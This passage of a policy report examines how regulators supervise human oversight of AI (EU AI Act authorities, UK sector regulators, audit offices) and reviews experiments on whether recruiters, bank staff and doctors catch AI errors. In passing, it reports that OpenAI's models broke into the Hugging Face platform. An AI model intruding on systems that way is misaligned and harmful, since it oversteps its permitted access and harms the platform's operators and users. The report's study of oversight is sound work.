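| Record | Logs show how long she spent and how often she disagreed with the tool | An inspector has only the company's word for what she did |
| Inspection | An official reads the logs, talks to Elena and gives her test cases | The logs may show an obvious problem that no official ever sees |
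| Order or fine | The supervisor makes the supermarket give her more time or stop using the tool | The supermarket can accept the findings and change nothing |
| Complaint route | A rejected applicant can ask the supervisor to investigate | The supervisor learns only about problems it happens to look for |

Organisations pay for their own assessments and records, but the government has to pay for inspectors, so a country can end up with a lot of paperwork that no official reads.

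Even a large regulator can inspect only a small share of the organisations it supervises. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, employs around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and an estimated 150,000 online services fall under its online safety rules, or about 2,500 for each specialist. These figures come from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a UK parliamentary transcript that the witnesses had not yet corrected. Ofcom's rules mostly concern online content, not human oversight, but any supervisor with a similar ratio has to choose its cases by risk and rely heavily on complaints.

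Complaints help only if people know where to send them. At the same hearing, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him. The software was worse at recognising Black faces. The driver struggled to find any way to resolve the problem other than going to court, which he could afford only because the commission supported him.

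### Four kinds of supervisor

Governments can give the job of checking human oversight to a new AI authority, the existing data protection authority or the regulators of each sector. They can also set up a council that coordinates other bodies but has no powers of its own. The table applies each design to a lender whose clerk confirms the software's refusals within seconds, as Achieng's lender in Kisumu might. It shows typical powers, which vary by country.

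| Supervisor | What it could do about the clerk | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI authority | Demand design documents and logs, order a proper review, fine the lender | Whether the review makes sense as a way of lending money |
| Data protection authority | Treat the refusals as solely automated decisions, order changes, fine the lender | AI that uses no personal data, such as software controlling a factory press |
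| Sector regulator, such as a central bank | Make proper review a condition of the lender's licence | Lenders it doesn't license, and the same software in other sectors |
| Coordinating council | Recommend that another body investigate | Anything that no other body wants to take on |

A dedicated authority gives people one place to complain and can follow a problem from the deployer back to the provider. At the UK hearing, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which also do much good and can do much damage, and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Stephenson replied that AI "is not one thing". Facial recognition in a shopping street and a general-purpose chatbot raise different problems, and a single authority would need staff who understand both, as well as hospitals and banks. It would compete for those staff with companies that pay more.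 It would also overlap with existing regulators, so a hospital might receive two sets of instructions about the same scanner.

A new authority isn't automatically independent either. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is attached to the ministry for digital transformation, which also promotes the use of AI. An agency in that position may find it awkward to order the government to stop using a popular system.

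Giving the job to data protection authorities is cheaper because many countries already have one. EU law requires those in member states to be independent, and they have experience with solely automated decisions, as the Dutch authority's fine against Uber shows. An authority can check whether a company used someone's data lawfully and whether a person really took part in the decision, but it's less suited to judging whether radiologists catch the tumours that their software misses. William Malcolm of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepted at the hearing that his office's remit is personal data, and that questions remain about how to regulate the large models that other products depend on.

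Sector regulators know what a competent decision looks like. A central bank's inspectors already read loan files, and a medicines agency that approves medical devices can refuse a diagnostic tool before any hospital uses it. Using them also avoids the cost of a new institution. But their coverage is uneven, and recruitment, for example, often has no regulator of its own. Stephenson said that in the UK, healthcare was well regulated but social security was less so. She cited the tax authority's attempt to find parents who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of those cases, the parents had not permanently left. Some had flown out and come home over the land border from Ireland, which the travel data didn't record.

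A sector regulator may have ample powers but be slow to use them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI risks, according to Mondaq's *The UK Treasury Committee disagrees with regulators approach to artificial intelligence*. The committee criticised their "wait-and-see" approach, which left consumers exposed to opaque automated decisions. Three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI.

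A coordinating council is the quickest and cheapest type of body to create. It can decide which regulator takes a case and stop regulators from issuing contradictory guidance. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in July 2020, links four regulators in this way. However, a council can't make a company such as a lender change anything, and if ministries run it, it may avoid questions about the government's own systems. It's nearly useless unless other bodies have real powers, but it can help when those bodies communicate poorly.

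### The EU's divided system

The EU combines all these designs, so news about enforcement is easy to misread. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office uses these powers on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but can't use them to inspect how a supermarket supervises its recruiting software.

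The AI Office is also small for its task. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). After OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

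Elena's tool will instead come under a national market surveillance authority, a type of body that has traditionally checked products such as toys and machinery. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, this authority will be able to demand the software company's documents, order either company to correct a fault, take the tool off the market and impose fines. But under the AI Act, financial regulators will normally check banks' high-risk systems, and data protection authorities will check many of those that police and border agencies use.

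Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents that the Act requires. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. Suppose the hiring tool marks down applicants who took time off to care for children. An equality commission that receives ten similar complaints might see the pattern before Elena or her employer does. It couldn't fine anyone under the AI Act, but it might be able to act under discrimination law.

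Member states have been slow to set up their part of this system. Each had to designate its authorities by August 2, 2025, including a single contact point for the public and other states. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. More states may have chosen their authorities, since a state can do so before it notifies a contact point.

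B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor when the EU's transparency rules for chatbots and manipulated images began to apply in August 2026, so there was no Danish route for complaints. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee wanted the government to create an independent National AI Office by the same month. BABL AI's *Irish AI Committee Calls for National AI Office and Stronger Rights Protections* describes the office as a contact point that would also coordinate policy across departments.

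The lack of authorities has done limited damage to human oversight so far because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. But an authority that hires its first inspectors only when those duties take effect will need time to learn how to tell good oversight from bad.

### The UK's sector regulators

The UK has no general AI law. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and each applies the laws it already enforces, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) gave evidence at a hearing in February 2026. None can approve or block an AI product before release. Companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said that it has "no veto as such".

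The witnesses disagreed somewhat about what they lacked. Malcolm thought the ICO had enough power to intervene, and the Data (Use and Access) Act was about to give it more. Under the Act, the ICO can compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report on the company's system. Such a report could be very useful for checking human oversight, because the expert could measure how long reviewers spend on each case.

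Stephenson said the EHRC was limited more by its capacity than by its powers. Its budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and stayed there until a small increase planned for 2026. She said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission also took on new work. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI capacity with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

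All three regulators were cautious about a single AI regulator and more open to a body that would coordinate them. They know the practical difficulties better than most, though they also have an interest in keeping their responsibilities and budgets.

### What the Joint Committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026. The committee was not persuaded that coordination would be enough, and it asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

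The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not sufficient" to make human involvement meaningful, according to its official summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wants clearer law on automated decisions and stronger protection against their misuse. UK law already refers to "meaningful human involvement", so the question is what a company must do to achieve it. Witnesses disagreed strongly about the 2025 reform. Malcolm said that safeguards remained central to it, while Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said that the government's approach and the new Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making".

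The committee found two main limits on regulators. First, they can't test a system before its release or stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk. Second, existing laws apply mainly when an organisation uses AI, which leaves deployers responsible even when the provider caused the problem. The committee thinks technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass on this liability. Elena's supplier could pass it on to her with one sentence in its instructions for use.

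Its 20 recommendations include a ban on some uses of AI, a duty to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and checks by every company in the supply chain. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The new regulator would write codes of practice, receive concerns from the public, monitor harm and punish wrongdoing. It could also take systems off the market.

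Prior approval would let a regulator reject a hiring tool that had no override button, or a supermarket's plan to have one recruiter read 2,000 applications in a day. The regulator couldn't know that a manager would halve the recruiter's reading time six months after the approval, so it would still need logs and inspections. The cost would depend partly on how many systems count as high-risk. If every employer had to seek approval separately for the same hiring tool, the regulator might use up its budget processing their requests.

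The government had two months to reply but missed the deadline of November 14, 2026. Open Rights Group complains about this in its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), and Privacy International writes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the date passed "with no commitments". The closest thing to an answer is a September 23 letter to a different committee, in which Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). This wording neither accepts nor rejects a new regulator. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it has not yet introduced a dedicated bill.

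A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, added to the pressure on November 18 with *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report deals mainly with advanced models, and the gaps it lists in UK law include access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

### Why AI safety institutes seldom supervise systems in use

The UK's AI Security Institute, a well-known public body with technical expertise, tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as do similar bodies in several other countries. These institutes don't normally check whether a bank's loan officers can overrule its software.

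Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found that the AI safety institutes in an eleven-member international network had no mandate to monitor systems after deployment or measure their effects on the people they score. They put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. They are generalising about bodies with different national roles, and both write for the Eticas Foundation, whose business is auditing deployed systems. But the UK's AI Security Institute supports their finding. It has no statutory power and companies deal with it voluntarily, so it couldn't make a bank open its files.

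Finding oversight failures also takes a different sort of evidence. An institute can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions from its own offices, but to find out whether Elena notices a bad ranking, someone has to see her screen, workload and instructions. A test of the model alone would give the same result for two companies using it, even if one had excellent oversight and the other had none. An institute's engineers could still help a regulator design test cases, provided the regulator had the legal power to use them.

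### Courts, ombudsmen and audit offices

Courts can get evidence that companies and ministries would not publish. In Buenos Aires, civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge against a facial recognition system that police could legally use only to find people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that technical examinations ordered by the court in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional. The organisations didn't need an AI law to sue, but they did need money and patience, and the ruling came after the searches.

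Ombudsmen charge complainants nothing and can examine how an agency treated people even where it broke no specific rule. Their findings usually don't bind the agency. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax administration's treatment of 232 families in 2017, more than three years before the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

National audit offices may be the most underused option. Almost every country has one, it normally reports to parliament, and it has a legal right to see government records, which outside auditors often lack. For example, Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across government databases, but the state refused it access. Audit offices can also question a ministry's spending on a system that its own staff can't control. They generally can't inspect private companies or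 impose fines.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022. Its audit framework covered whether people could check the algorithms' decisions, along with data quality, privacy, security and management. Six of the nine failed at least one basic requirement, though this result doesn't show how many failed on human review. The audit does show that a public auditor can include human review in an ordinary audit.

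Audits of this kind are rare in developing countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. For one of them, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient's condition may be getting worse. The software had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Eticas found gaps in data protection and in how the software's output fitted into the hospitals' decision-making.

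Eticas also audited a child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children in another Latin American country, and found that in practice the model mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report has never been released, so the families had no findings to take to a court or an ombudsman.

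## Do human overseers catch the errors?

Oversight clauses assume that a person who watches an AI system will notice when it is wrong and correct it. A regulator could confirm that Elena, the recruiter, has training, authority and a working override button without knowing whether she catches bad rankings. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares the assumption with research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them.

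### Green's case against oversight clauses

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score defendants or families for risk. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, require that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

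Green objects to each approach. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many high-stakes systems, because an official already makes the final decision in most courts and child-welfare offices. The restrictions also encourage agencies to add an official who approves the system's decisions with little or no review.

Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

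None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should have authority to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information. Green found that reviewers with this authority tend to override the system in the wrong cases, and that explanations can increase their trust in bad recommendations.

Green's second complaint is that oversight clauses make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. As Green points out, such a tool is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and in that case it needs a better safeguard than a judge's ability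 to ignore it.

Oversight clauses can also shift blame onto the person using the system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective could have been more careful, but the chief and the software companies had chosen to give the detective such a system.

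Green would instead make an agency justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't need more individual judgement than an algorithm allows, and that the system is reliable enough for the stakes. Robodebt would probably have failed at this first step. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to test that oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

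This proposal is sensible. It would be slow and expensive for minor systems, but Green limits it to high-stakes ones. His claim about human ability is more debatable. Much of his evidence comes from simple risk scores, and one of his own sources found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green calls the extent to which better design could improve oversight "an open empirical question", and later experiments help to answer it.

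### Recruiters and bank staff

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on oversight, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

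The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Participants followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

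But this modest influence still changed who got the job or loan. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. Overseers can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is working.

The researchers had warned participants in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this didn't solve the problem either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act depends on a similar idea when it asks providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias.

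The experiment is limited because doing sums is a poor substitute for a job, and because the researchers paid participants for picking strong performers, not for treating people fairly. But the payment rule may make the experiment more realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends such guidance, along with training and continuous monitoring of outcomes, all of which are the employer's responsibility.

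Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar pattern with race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the study, in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions to control how biased they were, and participants' choices shifted towards that bias. One remedy reduced the bias by 13%.

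### Doctors

Errors are easier to measure in medical experiments than in hiring experiments because a scan or test case usually has a right answer. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an early experiment that found large effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

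Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictional and was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. With a better product, doctors would meet fewer errors but might be less alert to them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which reports a randomised study of AI help for 101 generalist physicians, notes that high accuracy can make the remaining errors more likely to be missed.

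A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested whether citations help doctors check an AI's answers. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answers with their sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

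That is a net benefit, but an overseer's job is to reject the AI's answer when it is wrong. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Citations are supposed to make checking easier, but these wrong answers were especially persuasive when a source seemed to support them. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

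The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign which citations looked convincing, so a physician who already found the AI's answer attractive may have read its sources more generously. The result is still worrying because each physician had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and that precaution was not enough. Researchers often recommend it because it stops the AI's output from shaping a person's first impression.

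Other explanations have done little better. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Training looks somewhat more promising. People who encounter a system's mistakes during training can get better at spotting them later. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites recent work in which doctors may have benefited more from AI help when they also had AI-literacy training. But Green notes that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

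Some trials are more reassuring. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were considerably more accurate with AI than without it, and they adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 observations (0.2%).

However, the 0.2% covers all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 1% of them, one in five of its errors did harm, but if it was wrong in 10%, only one in 50 did. The 0.2% figure matters most to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. A regulator judging how well the pathologists oversee the AI needs to know what share of its errors they caught.

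*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a chatbot prepared information for specialists. The researchers could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors who had help were therefore probably not copying the AI's assessments, but the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if an assessment had been wrong.

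In these experiments, overseers catch some errors, so the results don't support a flat claim that people can't oversee AI. But overseers also miss many errors, and they do worst when the error looks well supported or when their employer rewards them for something other than catching errors.

### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to Elena, and the last column shows what a law can and can't require.

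| Condition | Elena meets it if | What could prevent it | What a law can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | She can change a ranking and the change takes effect | Another system rejects applicants before she sees them | Require the power and check that it works |
| Relevant information ("epistemic access") | She knows enough about the applicant, the tool and its likely errors | Missing files, or 14 seconds per case | Require training, documents and time, but not understanding |
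| Self-control | She can stay attentive and act on her judgement | Exhaustion or monotony | Limit workloads and shifts, but not stop her mind from wandering |
| Suitable intentions ("fitting intentions") | She wants to reduce the risks to applicants | A bonus for speed, or her own prejudice | Ban conflicting targets, but not make her care |

An overseer can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. An expert with plenty of time doesn't help if nobody acts on her objections, and a prejudiced recruiter may do more harm with full authority than with no authority.

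Sterz and colleagues found that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act broadly cover power, information and self-control. The Act includes little about intentions, although its fines give companies a reason to behave well. Inspectors can't see an overseer's motives, but a law can address some of the things that distort them, such as a conflict of roles. If Elena's manager judges her on how quickly she fills 40 jobs, she has a reason not to reopen rejected applications. A rule could require the employer to give the oversight task to someone else, or at least to leave it out of her productivity targets.

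Making overseers' work more satisfying could also help. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers can't prevent ill-intentioned oversight, but satisfying work may make good intentions more likely. Clicking "approve" 500 times a day would make them less likely.

Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they must file a report each time. This is a problem for any agency that asks for written reasons only when an official disagrees with the software. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including those in which the official agreed.

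Gaube and colleagues turn the ideas about power and information into more practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant warning signs are available and whether overseers can detect them and interpret them correctly. For intervention, they ask whether overseers can act and whether a feasible action exists. Applying this framework to a hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each rely on the other, so that neither takes responsibility. Rules that require two reviewers, like the EU's for facial recognition, could have the same weakness if the second reviewer can see what the first decided.

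They also divide oversight into layers. One person may check individual outputs in real time, while another looks for patterns over weeks and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. The second layer helps catch errors that are visible only across many outputs, such as the hiring tool's low scores for parents who took time off. A law that requires only a human in the loop would not require anyone to look for such patterns.

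### Requiring a test

A law can't directly require overseers to pay attention or understand what they review, but it could require evidence that their oversight works. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to mandate tests of human oversight, and Green's proposal includes experiments before an agency adopts a system.

Elena's employer could test whether she catches errors by mixing 20 deliberately wrong rankings into her normal work and counting how many she corrects. It should also count how many good rankings she changes, since she could catch every error by overruling every ranking.

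If Elena caught 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Twenty planted errors are enough to identify an overseer who misses nearly everything, but too few to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Testing several recruiters together would give the company a more precise result and put more emphasis on their working conditions than on any one person. The employer would have to make sure none of the planted errors affected a real applicant.

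Such tests work best for errors with a clear answer, such as a CV that the tool has misread. Fairness errors are harder to test for. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. They argue that a recruiter would have to apply EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and wouldn't be bound by the provider's statistical definition of fairness. Two competent lawyers might disagree about whether a ranking discriminates, so a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias led the recruiter to the wrong decision.

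A regulator would learn more from even an imperfect test of whether overseers catch errors than from a training certificate. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected a person's mere presence as a safeguard, and testing is one way to find out what difference that person makes.

### When the system is better than its overseer

Oversight is hardest to justify when the system is more accurate than the person checking it. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On the study's more typical emergency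 cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Suppose a physician with the lower of these scores reviews the AI's diagnoses of very hard cases, and the two make their mistakes independently. Only the AI would be right in about 53 of 100 cases, and only the physician in about 6. If she always preferred her own diagnosis, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. If she overruled the AI in exactly those 6 cases, it would rise to 89%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her too.

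Even that gain has been hard to achieve in trials with real doctors. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 is now old, and doctors have since had more practice with AI, but *AI Consilium* reports a similar pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors with AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

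If only accuracy matters, a second diagnosis from a less accurate doctor may therefore do more harm than good. Green partly agrees. He thinks governments should rely mainly on the algorithm when the system is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual judgement, and that too much human involvement in these cases could reduce the quality of decisions.

A reviewer can still check things other than the diagnosis. The facts in a simulated case are accurate, but a real patient's file may contain someone else's blood test. A nurse who knows the patient could notice this without being good at diagnosing rare diseases. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input. When a system is very accurate, people may be more useful checking the input than the output.

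Accountability is another common argument for human review. It is a good reason to make somebody responsible for a harmful diagnosis, but a weaker reason to make that person the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, enough information, and control over their own actions. By that standard, a doctor who can't tell whether the AI is right doesn't have enough information to be morally responsible for the diagnosis.

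Overseers seem to sense this. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. If a hospital makes such a doctor sign every diagnosis, the signature adds little real accountability. It would make more sense to hold the hospital's managers responsible for choosing the system, testing it and deciding which patients it may diagnose. They are the humans in command, and they don't need to be better diagnosticians than the AI to do those tasks.

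The argument from contestability is more convincing. An AI that is right 83% of the time is still wrong for 17 patients in 100, and some of them will know a relevant fact that the AI wasn't given. Achieng knew that she had changed her SIM card. When she asks for a review, she adds that fact to the case. The loan officer can then correct the decision if he understands why the fact matters and has the power to act on it, even if he is no more accurate than the model on average. Reviews that people request could therefore improve decisions even where routine reviews make them worse.

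HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly argues from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. That may be too strong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also thought they were better than the AI at assessing individual cases, yet most would have earned more by following it. Ambiguity is a good reason to gather more information, but a person won't necessarily interpret that information better than the AI.

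Routine review may also become less useful over time. As Gaube and colleagues point out, people who rely on AI get less practice and can lose the skills they need to oversee it. To maintain its doctors' skills, a hospital could have them diagnose some cases without AI. But if the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, the hospital would have to use simulated or past cases, or accept worse care for some patients. Lawmakers who require competent overseers will eventually have to decide who pays for this practice.

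### When the system is faster than its overseer

Some systems act before anyone can review their decisions. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in such an accident. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision to take control. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about three metres in that time.

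The operator could have braked earlier if she had been watching the road. But the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes, long enough for a person with nothing to do to stop paying attention. Her power to stop the car, which is the easiest of the four conditions to write into law, made no difference.

For systems like this, people have to do most of their work in advance. They can limit where and how fast the system operates, and build in an automatic brake. Sometimes they can slow the system down until an overseer can follow it, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact, and that developers may need to put guardrails in place before deployment. A policy that only requires a human on the loop would not cover any of these measures, and a company could use it to justify just hiring someone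 to watch a screen.

High volume causes the same problem even when no single decision is urgent. If a system makes 10,000 decisions an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, an organisation would need 500 people working at all times to review every decision. Five people could review only 1% of them. Like the sampling in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot, this can reveal a common fault but helps few of the people affected.

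## How strong are the requirements across developing countries?

The main cross-country studies suggest that few developing countries have a strong oversight requirement and that many have none. This evidence is indirect, because none of the studies counts how many countries have a strong requirement. They mostly count published documents, which are easier to find.

### Which countries promise human oversight?

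The broadest study is the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries. Adams and colleagues had researchers in each country answer a long questionnaire using public evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025, and a second team checked the answers. The index divides AI policy into 17 topics, including "Human Oversight and Determination". On each topic, the researchers looked for an adopted framework, which could be anything from a statute to a guideline, and for government initiatives, such as audits, programmes or training courses.

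The researchers found that 72 of the 135 countries (53%) had a framework covering human oversight. Only transparency was more common, with 78 countries. In Africa, more countries covered oversight than any other topic.

The table shows the results by region. The last column covers all 17 topics together, as do the index's regional figures on legal force.

| Region | Countries in the index | With an oversight framework | With a government initiative on oversight | Binding share of frameworks, all topics |
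|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 15 | 5 | 23% |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 13 | 9 | 20% |
| Caribbean | 8 | 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Europe | 32 | 27 | 12 | 64% |
| Middle East | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6% |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 1 | 68% |
| South and Central America | 14 | 6 | 3 | 34% |
| World | 135 | 72 | 35 | 40% |

At most 35 of the 72 countries with an oversight framework (49%) had taken any visible step to carry it out, because some of the 35 countries with an initiative may have no framework. In Africa, it was at most five of 15. The worldwide average for all topics was 55%. Governments therefore promise human oversight more often than most other things about AI, but they act on that promise less often.

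### How many of the promises are binding?

In the count of 72, a guideline counts the same as a statute. Across all topics, 78% of the framework cases in developing countries were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones. (A "case" is one topic covered in one country, so a single broad law can count several times.) The average developing country had frameworks on 4.7 of the 17 topics, which works out to binding rules on about one topic, compared with about six in the average developed country.

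Outside Europe and Northern America, 43 countries had a human oversight framework. If 22% of those frameworks are binding, as in developing countries generally, then roughly nine of the 98 developing countries in the index had a binding oversight rule. Fewer would have one that also names a duty-holder and has a working enforcer.

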